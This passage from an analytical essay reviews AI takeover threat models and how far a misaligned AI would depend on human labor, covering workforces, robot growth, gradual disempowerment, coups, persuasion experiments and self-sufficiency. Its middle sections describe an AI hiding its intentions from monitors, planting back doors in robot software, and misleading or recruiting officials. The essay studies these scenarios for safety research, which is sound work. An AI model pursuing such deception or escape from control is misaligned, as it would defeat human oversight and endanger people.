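The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build many kinds of larger things. Smaller objects are faster to build, just as bacteria multiply faster than large organisms, and Forethought thinks the amount of physical labor could eventually double in days or weeks.

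In Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI goes almost directly to nanotechnology. Forethought puts nanotechnology last, after a large expansion of ordinary factories and robots, although it acknowledges that AI might develop it sooner. The two views differ mainly over the order of events, which largely determines whether an AI needs one recruit or millions of employees.

### What AI direction could add

Forethought estimates that AI-directed labor could raise physical output about tenfold before robots take over the work. It gets this figure by multiplying three gains.

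| Source of the gain | Increase in output | Forethought's basis |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | About 2x | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run organizations | About 3x | The best firms are about 3 times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | About 2x | People whose office work AI has taken over switch to manual work |

The product is 12, which Forethought rounds down to about 10.

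The estimate for individual workers uses the top of the measured range and assumes that AI could bring almost everyone up to it. But some of the best workers are more productive because of strength, dexterity or long practice, which an AI can't supply through a headset. On the other hand, an AI might find better methods than even the best workers use now. Forethought also cites the pay of US laborers, which ranges from $13 to $26 an hour, but pay depends on location and local competition for workers as well as on output.

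The threefold gain for firms is less certain. A leading firm may owe its productivity to newer machines, a better location or better staff as well as good planning. AI advice could quickly improve another firm's planning but couldn't immediately give it the same machines. And if leading firms tend to employ the best workers, multiplying the first two gains counts part of that advantage twice.

The doubling of the manual workforce has the least support. Forethought says that it "could easily be another 2X" and gives no source. Doubling would require as many people to move into manual work as already do it, and the newcomers would need tools, materials and somewhere to work. Without more equipment, such as furnaces for making steel, twice as many workers would not produce twice as much.

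Because the gains multiply, moderate errors in each have a large combined effect. If each gain were half as large as Forethought supposes, the factors would be 1.5, 2 and 1.5, and output would rise 4.5-fold instead of tenfold. Forethought calls the note rough and doesn't claim much confidence in its methods. But even a 4.5-fold increase would give an AI a good reason to employ people for a while instead of waiting for robots.

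### How quickly robots could replace the workers

How long the AI needs these people depends on how fast robots can multiply. One of Forethought's methods for estimating this compares the annual output of US manufacturing with the value of its machines and buildings. Forethought gives $2.6 billion of output in 2022 and $5.4 billion of capital, but evidently means trillions, since the US economy was then worth about $26 trillion and manufacturing makes up roughly a tenth of it. The error doesn't change the ratio, so the sector would still take about 2.1 years to produce as much as its machines and buildings are worth. Forethought shortens this to a year or less by assuming that superhuman management would make factories two to four times as productive.

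Damon Binder, a senior researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, gives a more detailed calculation in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He supposes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do people's work at a competitive cost, has arrived. He argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also control robots, and he assumes no other new technology.

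Binder uses the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and companion tables that record the equipment and buildings each industry holds. An aircraft factory needs aluminum, an aluminum smelter needs electricity and ore, and a power station needs machinery, so no industry can grow for long unless its suppliers grow too. The mathematician John von Neumann devised a way to calculate the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow. Binder applies this method to an economy in which robots and computer chips, made in its own factories, do all the work. He finds that output could double roughly every year, or in well under two years once he includes construction delays. Making the robots and chips ten times as expensive would barely change the growth rate, because they are a small part of total output.

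A simpler economy with only one product shows why removing the limit on labor matters so much. Suppose 100 machines make 100 new ones in a year, after replacing any that wear out. If there are always enough robots to operate them, there will be 200 machines after one year and 400 after two. If people take half of the new machines for other uses, growth falls to 50% a year and doubling takes between 20 and 21 months, close to the 20 months that Binder gives for an economy that reinvests half its output. But with a fixed human workforce, many of the new machines would stand idle, so nobody would build them. Binder says this is why people today consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces.

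Yearly doubling applies to an economy that has already automated everything. Binder uses a simpler model with 71 sectors that starts from today's economy, and finds that overall production would take several years to double, because autonomous robots and the machine tools needed to make more of them are scarce. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two, while robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years.

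During this boom, investors would outbid everyone else for construction workers, and Binder thinks more people might go to work in factories. Ordinary investment drives his model, which contains no misaligned AI. The resulting workforce is much like the one Kokotajlo describes, but people would probably have to stay for several years instead of 18 months.

An individual robot could pay for itself much sooner. In Binder's example, a $30,000 robot works around the clock in place of a person who costs $30 an hour, so it recovers its price in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. A robot that cost $100,000 and worked half as fast as a person would need about 6,700 hours, or nine months. Neither calculation includes electricity, repairs or the computing that controls the robot.

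The number of robots could take much longer than six weeks to double, even if each robot pays for itself in that time. In a similar hypothetical example from Forethought, a $100,000 robot does $240,000 worth of work a year and pays for itself in five months. Forethought estimates that doubling the number of these robots would take between one and two years, because it would require new factories, which now take a year or two to build. Cheap AI labor might shorten the doubling time to about a year. In the real world, Forethought concludes, the first doublings would probably take "a few years".

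Later doublings should be faster, because manufacturers usually get better at making things as they make more of them. Forethought expects the number of robots to double one to five times before their growth rate doubles. If that takes three doublings, and the first three last a year each, the next three would last six months each. After four and a half years there would be 64 times as many robots, and half of them would be no more than six months old. With growth like this, people might go from necessary to unnecessary quite suddenly, even after a slow start.

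### The last task in 20

Robots might still be unable to do some jobs. Binder replies that if people had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. The arithmetic is correct if every task takes equal time. If 100 workers divide their time evenly among 20 tasks, each task uses the labor of five people. Once robots learn 19 of the tasks, all 100 people can work on the last one, which is enough labor for 20 times the output.

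For this to work, the last task must take up a 20th of all working hours. If it took up a fifth, output could grow only fivefold. The other 95 people must also be able to learn the task. If output doubled every year, it would grow 20-fold in about 4.3 years, and a task that took ten years to learn would become a bottleneck well before that point. Timothy Lee also objects that the leftover tasks would be scattered across the economy. Binder answers that by the time production had grown 20-fold, someone would probably have found a way to automate them.

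Even if Binder is right about growth, his argument doesn't make an AI less dependent on people. In the example, all 100 workers still have jobs, and the whole enlarged economy would stop if they went on strike or the AI killed them, because they do the one task its machines can't. Very fast growth requires robots to do most tasks, but an AI that wants to do without people needs robots to do every task its survival depends on. There could therefore be a long period in which the robot economy doubles every year or two but a strike could still stop it.

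### An open workforce and a hidden intention

These scenarios employ many people, but almost none of the jobs have to be secret. The zones in *AI 2027* can advertise openly because the work is legal and well paid. Workers there, like the 10,000 factory workers in the earlier example, have no secret to keep, so the difficulty of keeping a large conspiracy quiet doesn't limit how many the AI can employ. Karnofsky's human allies are an exception, but an AI already running respectable companies would have less use for them.

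The AI has to hide its intention, mainly from the people who test, monitor and authorize it. In *AI 2027* these people come close to stopping it. A whistleblower gives the *New York Times* a memo about the suspected misalignment of Agent-4, Agent-5's predecessor, and a committee of company and government representatives then votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. If two of the six had voted the other way, the committee would have decided to stop using it before anyone had built a zone or hired a worker.

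Shulman thinks the decisive failure would come at a similar point. He thinks people should above all watch the software that controls AI systems' motives and actions, because once the AIs have taken over that software, every later report will look reassuring. Karnofsky's back doors would be hard to notice for much the same reason. Someone assembling a robot by hand probably couldn't see one, but a security engineer examining the robot's software might.

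The AI would have to keep up this deception for as long as it needed people, which could be several years on Binder's figures, and a great many copies of it would have to cooperate. Karnofsky expects people to catch some AIs stealing or lying, but he doesn't expect the whole world to stop using AI as a result. His expectation is plausible if each incident looks like an isolated fault, but less plausible if investigators find that many copies share the same plan.

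The AI would also need governments to keep permitting the work. Binder argues that a permanent ban on automation would be very hard to maintain, because a state that banned the robots would lose the profits to its neighbors. Shulman expects somewhere like the United Arab Emirates to welcome the factories if larger countries refused them. Both arguments apply to automation that looks beneficial to whoever allows it. Shulman notes that an AI takeover is in no state's interest, so clear evidence of hostile intent would give rival governments a shared reason to close the factories. If they closed them while the AI still needed human builders, it would lose most of its workforce at once.

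## Scenarios that work through political power and surrendered control

An AI that needs a government's permission to keep employing people would be in a much more secure position if the government couldn't withdraw that permission. This could happen gradually, with AI systems coming to make the decisions while officials and managers keep their jobs, so the AI never has to recruit anyone. An AI could also seize a state, or steer the people who run it, and then use the state's employees.

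### People who keep their jobs but not the decisions

In the first part of *What failure looks like*, Christiano argues that machine learning works best on goals that are easy to measure. A developer can train a system to persuade Bob to vote for Alice by trying many messages and seeing which ones work. Training a system to help Bob decide whether he should vote for Alice is much harder, because trial and error can't show whether he chose well. Christiano expects society to get more and more of what it can measure and to lose control of the rest. Police forces would reduce complaints and make people feel safer, but eventually they would do this by suppressing complaints and hiding their own failures. Investors would own shares in increasingly profitable companies, while their advisers misled them about what the money was achieving.

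Ordinary employees do all the human work in this scenario. A police chief who used the software would probably report better figures than one who refused, so each decision to rely on it would look sensible. Christiano expects many people to sense that something has gone wrong, but he thinks their attempts at reform would be poorly directed. A state that restrained its AI would fall behind economically and militarily.

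In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk, Christiano compares AI systems to employees. He says that once people have delegated work to 100 billion AI systems, it is too late to change course, because together they are far more powerful than humanity and could stop anyone who tried. By Karnofsky's figures, 100 billion is about 20 times the world's working-age population.

The second part of *What failure looks like* adds systems that seek influence for themselves. Training could favor them by accident, since being useful is a good way both to gain influence and to score well in training. Besides the sudden cascade of failures, Christiano describes a version without any visible catastrophe. Armies, police forces and government departments become more automated, until military leaders issue an order that isn't carried out. They try to respond, but their response depends on the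 same automated systems.

No human takes part in the decisive step of this version, but only because machines had already replaced the soldiers who would once have received the order. The scenario therefore needs almost no human labor during the seizure but a great deal beforehand, from everyone who bought, installed and came to rely on those machines.

### Why institutions that need fewer people heed them less

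Christiano's second part depends on AI systems that seek influence. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control even if no AI sought power. According to the paper, economies and governments mostly serve people because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because these institutions need people's work. That need is easy to overlook because every society has had it.

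In the United States, consumer spending is around 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income has gone to workers for over a century. Companies have to attract workers and customers, and customers mostly get their money by working. If AI did the work, most people would lose their wages, which are their main source of influence over what companies make. Unions couldn't threaten to stop production, and companies in a harmful industry could use AI if people refused to work for them.

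Governments have a similar reason to listen to workers. Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on people's work. A general strike that stops half of that work cuts revenue by 40%. If taxes on AI profits later provide 90% of revenue and taxes on people's work only 10%, the same strike costs the government 5%. People could therefore keep the right to strike but lose most of the power it gives them over the government.

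Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a "rentier state", which lives mainly on income such as oil revenue. It needs its citizens' taxes less and can spend this income on keeping the army and the elite loyal. *Position* (2026), which advocates a tax on AI, uses the same comparison but claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where average incomes are fairly high. The comparison is more useful without the claim, because people can be prosperous and still have little say in how their country is run. Kulveit and colleagues call this outcome relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people can't reliably get even food and energy, because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and other resources.

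Oil income doesn't always weaken democracy. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. A long-established democracy that automated its economy might also stay democratic, but Norway's government still relies on people to staff its ministries and army, and a fully automated state wouldn't.

A state's dependence on soldiers and police may matter more than its dependence on taxes. According to Kulveit and colleagues, even a totalitarian state needs people in its security forces. If it treats them too badly, or does too much harm to the population they come from, it risks a coup or a refusal to fight. Automated forces would weaken this limit, and better surveillance could let a government stop protests before they grew.

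Competition gives institutions a reason to automate anyway. A firm that insists on close human oversight may lose business to one that doesn't. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) expects military leaders to conclude that keeping human operators is also a disadvantage, because refusing a superior system could look irresponsible. The paper suggests arms control in which each country would insist that its adversaries keep people in charge of their weapons.

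People could lose influence before AI replaces them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, argues that workers will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams are more efficient, but their work reflects the AI's values more than their human members', important work could drift away from human values while people still do some of it, and counting employees wouldn't reveal the change.

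Kulveit and colleagues also expect firms and individuals to spend less on training people once automation seems likely. This makes automation harder to reverse. A ministry that still has experienced staff could stop using an AI system within weeks, but one that stopped training staff ten years earlier might have nobody who knows how to do the work.

### Objections to gradual disempowerment

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes from August 2025, accepts that most people could lose power but doubts that everyone would. If wages disappeared, income would go to the owners of capital, who are people. Even if AI systems earned wages, they are easily copied, so competition could push their wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax anything above that. On this view, the likely result is a small, very powerful group of human owners.

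However, ownership may not guarantee control. In Christiano's scenario, investors legally own their companies but don't know what those companies are doing. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI systems to make more and more spending and investment decisions, at a scale and speed that people can't check. Even according to the notes, people could lose influence if the AIs acting for them represented them badly. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how faithfully AI systems would serve their owners, not about who would hold the shares.

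Another question in the notes is how the most powerful people would lose control. A few dozen people lead the main AI companies and the governments that matter most, and if they had truthful AI advisers, they would know what was coming. They would also deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier because cheaters can expect retaliation. The notes include a guess, not based on a calculation, that a scenario in which everyone loses power despite AI that does what people want is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Whether the powerful would lose control matters here because if a small group kept it through obedient machines, the result would be a human dictatorship, not an AI takeover.

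Gradual disempowerment would differ most from other takeover scenarios if AI systems stayed slightly misaligned for many years. According to the notes, this probably wouldn't last, because millions of AIs, thinking more than 100 times as fast as people, could be working to correct the problem. They would either succeed or be misaligned enough to sabotage the work, in which case the scenario would become a more familiar kind of takeover. The notes also include a third possibility, in which the AIs neither sabotage the work nor care much about helping.

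Democracies might not correct the problem as it developed, though many people hope they would. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal responsibility for AI agents, points out that people will keep the power to vote, choose representatives and regulate AI. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that elections could continue and matter less, because politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law was. Redistribution wouldn't fully solve this either, because if the state paid everyone an income from taxes on AI, people would depend on a state that needed them less.

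The effect of a vote depends partly on who carries out the result. Human officials can usually implement a new government's policy even if they dislike it, and can return to older methods if the software fails. Sienicki and Sienicki say that disempowerment is permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to restore it. By that standard, a society whose people still ran its power stations, courts and army could be in serious trouble without being permanently disempowered.

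Handing decisions to AI systems wouldn't always be a loss. According to the notes, systems that really shared people's aims might govern better than people do, and refusing to let them could be a grave mistake. If people willingly handed over control, and would still approve once they understood the results, that wouldn't be a takeover.

The gradual route may involve nearly every working person in a country for years. These workers can slow or reverse the change while institutions still need them, so the danger grows as institutions need fewer of them.

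### Whose cooperation a coup needs

If an AI tried to take over a state quickly, people would still be doing the state's work. Coups give some evidence of how many of them would have to cooperate. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh explains a coup as a problem of coordination within the armed forces. Most officers want above all to avoid fighting one another and to end up on the winning side, so each tries to predict what the others will do. The plotters try to make their victory look certain, often by seizing a broadcasting station and announcing that they have already won.

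Expectations alone can decide whether a coup gets support. Suppose each of ten commanders will support a coup only if he expects at least five of the others to do so. None will join if they all expect only two others to, but all ten will if a convincing broadcast makes them expect six, even though their opinion of the government hasn't changed.

Coups can therefore begin with very few people. In Ghana in February 1966, about 600 soldiers from a northern garrison formed the core of the force that overthrew President Kwame Nkrumah while he was abroad. The presidential guard fought back, but most of the army accepted the result. In Spain in February 1981, Lieutenant Colonel Antonio Tejero and about 200 members of the Civil Guard, a militarized police force, seized the lower house of parliament and held the cabinet and some 350 deputies overnight. The coup failed after King Juan Carlos appeared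 on television in uniform and told the armed forces to defend the constitution, and nearly all of the regional commanders obeyed him.

Both cases had hundreds of active participants, but the outcome depended on thousands of other people who could have opposed the plotters or joined them. Although two cases can't establish a rule, they suggest that counting only the plotters greatly understates how much human cooperation a coup needs, even if most of that cooperation is soldiers staying in their barracks.

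A successful coup would give an AI an existing army, tax office and payroll, but the AI would still have to keep its soldiers and officials cooperating.

### AI-enabled coups

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could remove the need for this cooperation. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them, so that a very small group, or even one person, could stage a coup. AI developers could also build systems with secret loyalties, which governments might unknowingly put into their armies. Forethought's shorter version, *AI-enabled coups*, adds that a few people might gain exclusive access to AI better than any human expert at planning, hacking or designing weapons. It considers heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies the most likely plotters.

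These would be coups by people, but a misaligned AI could benefit from the same changes and might not need an accomplice. A president who replaced his soldiers with supposedly loyal machines would no longer have soldiers who could refuse his orders, or any to protect him if the machines turned out to be disloyal. The people who bought and installed the machines would have done most of the preparation for an AI takeover while believing they were strengthening the president.

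Before armies automate, an AI could study which officers were likely to support a coup and write messages to influence them. Singh argues that influencing what officers expect of one another is the most important part of a coup, so this would be a significant contribution. But commanders can telephone one another to ask who is in charge, and they can see what is happening outside. A false impression of who is in charge would have to survive those checks long enough to become true, and soldiers would still have to hold the buildings in the meantime.

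An AI could also try to influence a government without a coup. In *What failure looks like*, systems gain influence by making recommendations that seem reasonable, so that officials consult them more often. Agent-5's warnings about Chinese weapons have a similar effect in *AI 2027*. Neither case involves an accomplice, but the AI needs officials to believe its advice and sign the orders, and their existing staff to carry them out.

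### The labor in an influence campaign

Spreading political messages also takes people, and AI can already do much of this work. In February 2018, the US Justice Department indicted Russia's Internet Research Agency, a company that ran fake social media accounts. According to the indictment, the agency employed hundreds of people, and by July 2016 more than 80 of them were working on the project aimed at Americans. By September 2016, its wider program, which also addressed audiences in Russia and elsewhere, had a monthly budget of more than 73 million rubles (over $1.25 million).

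The agency's staff also recruited Americans to act for them at rallies, without revealing who was behind the requests. They paid one person to build a cage on a truck and another to portray Hillary Clinton in a prison uniform. These Americans were hired proxies in much the same sense as people who do errands for an AI. However, performing at a rally is much less demanding than breaking the law or risking one's life.

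In July 2024, the Justice Department described a Russian operation that used AI software to create and run fake personas, and said it had searched 968 accounts. The number of people involved can't be inferred from the number of accounts, so the operation can't be compared directly with the agency's staff. The labor in individual conversations is easier to compare. A million 14-minute conversations would take about 233,000 hours, or a year's work for about 117 people at 2,000 hours each. AI can hold those conversations simultaneously, with only a few people to choose the targets and maintain the accounts, and an AI acting for itself might not need those people either.

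This saving would matter little if AI were less persuasive than the people it replaced. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. They first posted the work as a preprint in June 2026 and have since revised it. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a person or an AI that tried to persuade them, and rated the proposal again. They were not told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

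| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they produced (percentage points) | AI's additional shift (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the proposals, researched them for about eight hours each, and could win up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them practiced against the AI and studied what it would have written in their place. In comparisons within the same experiment, this coaching reduced the debaters' deficit against the AI from 6.0 points to 4.1, but their own persuasiveness improved too little to distinguish from chance.

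The AI's advantage came mainly from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters, its lead over the coached group disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate ones did. The AI was therefore doing the work of a well-prepared debater much faster, rather than using some irresistible technique, and that kind of advantage saves labor.

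The fourth experiment measured behavior. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after chatting with an AI or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for it. The AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence, more than three times the canvassers' 6.6 pence.

Most of these effects didn't last. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues got new ratings from 2,782 participants in the first three experiments, usually about ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect among them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about 4.5 months later. An AI that wanted lasting political support would probably have to keep talking to people, which takes an AI little effort but only works if people are willing to keep listening.

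### Winning an argument and giving an order

The conditions in these experiments were very different from those in a military command. The participants were paid volunteers who risked at most £1, while an officer who joins a coup risks prison or death. The officer also gets most of his information about the plan's chances from colleagues he has known for years, whereas the persuaders in the experiments were strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that login and verification systems may stop an AI from reaching the people it wants to persuade.

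Even if an AI persuades the officer, he also needs to expect others to join him. In the example with ten commanders, an AI could privately convince all of them that the government should go, and nothing would happen if each still expected the others to stay loyal. By contrast, soldiers obey a general's order because they recognize his rank, expect their comrades to obey, and know that the army punishes refusal. An AI that has won an argument has none of these advantages unless it can speak through someone who holds the rank.

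An AI that recruits people in secret also risks being reported by those who refuse. In the experiments, 48% of the participants who initially opposed a proposal supported it after talking to the AI. If an AI could recruit officers at the same rate, which is surely far too optimistic, it would need to approach about 21 to recruit ten, and any of the 11 who refused could report it.

Persuasion may be more useful to an AI that doesn't ask anyone to join a plot. A minister who accepts a misleading assessment and signs an order has full legal authority, and the officials below have no obvious reason to refuse. The AI needs to convince perhaps one person or one committee of something much less shocking than a coup. The experiments didn't test whether AI can mislead experienced officials who have their own advisers, and the 14-minute conversations with volunteers are weak evidence either way.

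### Political tasks that still need people

Current AI could replace many of the people who prepare a seizure of power, but far fewer of those who carry it out. The table gives a rough judgment for a state whose army and government still consist mainly of people.

| Task | Who has usually done it | What an AI still needs people for |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and gathering information | Plotters and their staff | Little, if it has access to the right data |
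| Persuading the public | Campaigners, journalists and paid commentators | Little for text, more where personal trust matters |
| Drafting laws and handling paperwork | Civil servants | Approving the results and dealing with exceptions |
| Giving orders that others accept as valid | Ministers, judges and commanders | Holding the office and answering for the order |
| Guarding buildings and making arrests | Soldiers and police | Nearly all of it |

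Issuing a valid order may take only one person in the right office, whom an AI could mislead, threaten or recruit. But guarding buildings and making arrests took hundreds of armed people in Ghana and Spain, and would take many more if the rest of the army resisted. Those people don't have to know that an AI is involved, but they must believe that the order is legitimate, or at least that everyone else will obey it.

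To seize a state today, an AI would need the people who carry the state's weapons to obey it and enough other people not to resist. Both requirements could weaken as governments automate. Officials who approve whatever the software recommends provide little check on it, even though they still hold office. Robots and autonomous weapons could replace soldiers, but many people would first have to build and maintain them.

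## The objection that AI hardware cannot run without people

Skeptics of AI takeover often point out that people do nearly all the physical work of powering, repairing and replacing an AI's chips. They argue that an AI that killed those people, or lost their cooperation, would soon stop working.

The objection applies however intelligent the AI is. A superintelligence might know exactly which cable has failed, but a person or robot would still have to repair it. The objection also applies however quickly the AI wins, because an AI that defeated every army in a week would still need electricity afterward.

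Without people, the electricity supply would probably fail first. Gas and coal power stations need regular fuel, and crews have to repair lines and equipment. A data center's backup generators usually have enough fuel for a few days at most. If an AI solved the power shortage, it would still slowly lose its chips. Most would last for years, but replacing them would be much harder than restoring power, because a chip factory depends on specialized suppliers around the world.

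### RAND's four requirements

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a May 2025 report by the US policy research institute RAND, makes the ability to operate without people a formal requirement for an AI to be an extinction threat. RAND scientist Michael Vermeer describes the research in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They then tried to disprove it with scenarios involving nuclear war, engineered diseases and climate change. They considered only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try.

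The team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the goal of causing it, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and the ability to keep operating without human support.

Disease shows why the last requirement matters. Vermeer points out that even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The AI would therefore have to keep attacking isolated communities after most of the people who maintained it had died. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's judgment that by then the infrastructure AI currently depends on "would almost certainly shut down", which would disable the AI before it could kill the survivors.

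This reasoning applies even to an AI that doesn't care about its own survival, since it would have to keep running long enough to kill everyone. But it doesn't apply to an AI that wrongly believes its robots could manage without people. Such an AI might kill billions of people and then fail, which would be far worse than any disaster in history, though not extinction.

AI doesn't meet RAND's requirement today, but Vermeer accepts that someone could plausibly build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally. The team also deliberately set a high bar by counting only the death of everyone, not a global catastrophe or the collapse of society. Its report therefore has little bearing on an AI whose goal is to govern people rather than kill them.

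### What self-sufficient AI would have to do

Ajeya Cotra proposes self-sufficient AI as a milestone for forecasting when this dependence could end. She counts an AI population as self-sufficient if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely after every human had died. She chose this milestone partly because AIs that killed everyone before reaching it would be "taking themselves down with us".

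The definition requires more than survival. At first, the AIs could multiply by making their software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. Once those savings ran out, they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and construct buildings and power sources for the chips. An AI population that could maintain today's data centers for 30 years but couldn't build a chip factory would be extremely dangerous, but it would not be self-sufficient in Cotra's sense.

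Knowing how to do all this isn't enough either. If AI could operate a power station through robots but people still ran the real ones, the AIs might be unable to build and install robots fast enough to replace those people if they died. Cotra considers it useful that the definition makes the forecast depend on what companies have actually deployed. She expects them to deploy quickly, and doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the systems were capable.

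A later post on Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, divides the transition more finely, based on what would happen to an industry's output if all its human workers disappeared. In every major industry so far, output would fall to zero, because even the best combine harvester can't run without people. The post's first stage, "adequacy", begins when machines could produce anything at all by themselves. "Parity" comes when losing the AIs would reduce output more than losing the people, and "supremacy" when output would rise if the people left.

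Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that people and AI working together make 100 chips a year. AI would have reached adequacy if it could make one chip a year without people, parity if it could make ten without people but people could make only five without AI, and supremacy if removing the people raised output to 105. An AI at adequacy would still have a strong reason to keep its human workers, since it would make 99% fewer new chips without them. If more than one chip wore out each year, its stock would also shrink, so it could still depend on people despite being able to make chips without them.

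Cotra expects the early part of this transition to be hard to see, because robots will be common but people will still do miscellaneous tasks throughout the industry, and nobody will be sure how replaceable those people are. A company would have no commercial reason to test this by sending them all home.

### Why Cotra and Lee disagree

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population is more likely than not within ten years and might exist within five. Timothy Lee, who discusses his doubts with her in Asterisk, gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

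Lee's first reason is tacit knowledge, meaning skills that people have but haven't written down. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left their machines and textbooks behind, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things such as which settings prevent a particular fault on a particular machine. A very intelligent AI would also have the textbooks, but not the experience.

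Cotra has two replies. AI companies could train systems on this work before the workers disappeared, because automating it would be profitable. Or AI could become good enough at learning to pick up unfamiliar jobs by trial and error. Lee doubts that automation would be so clearly profitable. He expects that chip factories have already automated most of their routine work, and that people remain to make occasional repairs that require rare knowledge. But if the people with this knowledge are the bottleneck in chip production, as Lee suspects, companies have a good reason to record it. Tacit knowledge therefore seems a bigger obstacle to an AI that loses its workers suddenly than to one that first works beside them for ten years.

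Lee's second reason is that the remaining human tasks would be scattered. Someone has to climb telephone poles, crawl under floors to connect fiber-optic cables, and deal with whatever the machines can't handle at a mine in Chile. Each job might take little time, but the person has to be there. This affects how many people would be needed, which is their main disagreement about numbers. Cotra suggests that an AI civilization of reasonable size would need millions of bodies, but that perhaps only thousands would have to be human. Lee thinks it would take far more people, probably tens of millions, though he later says he isn't sure of the order of magnitude.

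A rough calculation supports Lee, at least for an economy like today's. Staffing one post around the clock takes about five people, allowing for shifts and leave, so 5,000 people could staff 1,000 posts. If the AI's supply chain had 20,000 sites (an illustrative number), including mines, ports, substations and factories, and each needed one post, the total would be 100,000 people. Thousands would be enough only if most sites could run with nobody present, or if a few traveling crews could reach them before anything important stopped. An AI could also use fewer sites by making fewer kinds of product, but nobody has worked out how simple a chip-making economy could be.

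The third dispute is over robot bodies. Cotra says that manufacturers already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, and she suspects that their main limitation is software. If so, a breakthrough in AI could make existing robots useful very quickly. Lee thinks the hardware is also far behind, especially the hands. A human hand has many touch sensors, moves precisely, and can pick something up without crushing it. Clara Collier, who moderated the exchange, mentions the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that current sensors can't record the signals a robot would need to learn such skills. Others reply that robots could combine different sensors, as self-driving cars add radar and lidar to their cameras.

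Lee puts even more weight on durability. A prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery, and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades. Keeping a million robots working would take 100,000 replacements a year if each lasted ten years, but 52 million replacements or major repairs a year if each lasted a week.

Frequent breakdowns wouldn't necessarily stop a robot economy. If a robot worked 150 hours before breaking and other robots could repair it with ten hours of labor, repairs would take about a fifteenth of all robot labor. But if the repair took 200 hours, counting the work of making the parts, the robots couldn't keep up with their own maintenance. The ratio of repair labor to hours worked between breakdowns may matter more than the number of robots.

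The number of robots could grow quickly. If manufacturers started at Cotra's loose figure of 10,000 humanoid robots a year and doubled production annually, they would have made more than a million by the end of the seventh year and about ten million by the end of the tenth. They would pass 100 million in the 14th year and a billion in the 17th. Cotra's ten years are therefore possible if millions of robots are enough and the robots last. Lee expects it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a good prototype to between 100 million and a billion cheap, repairable robots, and he doesn't think a good prototype exists yet.

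He bases much of this on delivery robots and driverless cars. Six years before the exchange, he saw small sidewalk robots delivering lunches at a university and thought they would soon be everywhere. The company that makes them has grown a great deal, but its robots are still uncommon. Waymo's driverless cars handled 99% of situations correctly about ten years ago, but predicting when they would reach 99.99% proved very hard. Both cases show that a machine can work years before it is common. They are weaker evidence about the period Cotra expects, in which far more capable AI would be designing the machines and planning the factories.

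Lee also thinks AI could run a whole society through willing people with cameras and earpieces at least a decade before robots could affordably do everything. That earlier milestone matters more for takeover than full self-sufficiency. He hopes people wouldn't tolerate this arrangement, but their refusal would be a political obstacle rather than a technical one.

### How many people sustain AI today

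Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI population, and Lee agrees. Published employment figures allow a partial check of that guess, starting with data centers.

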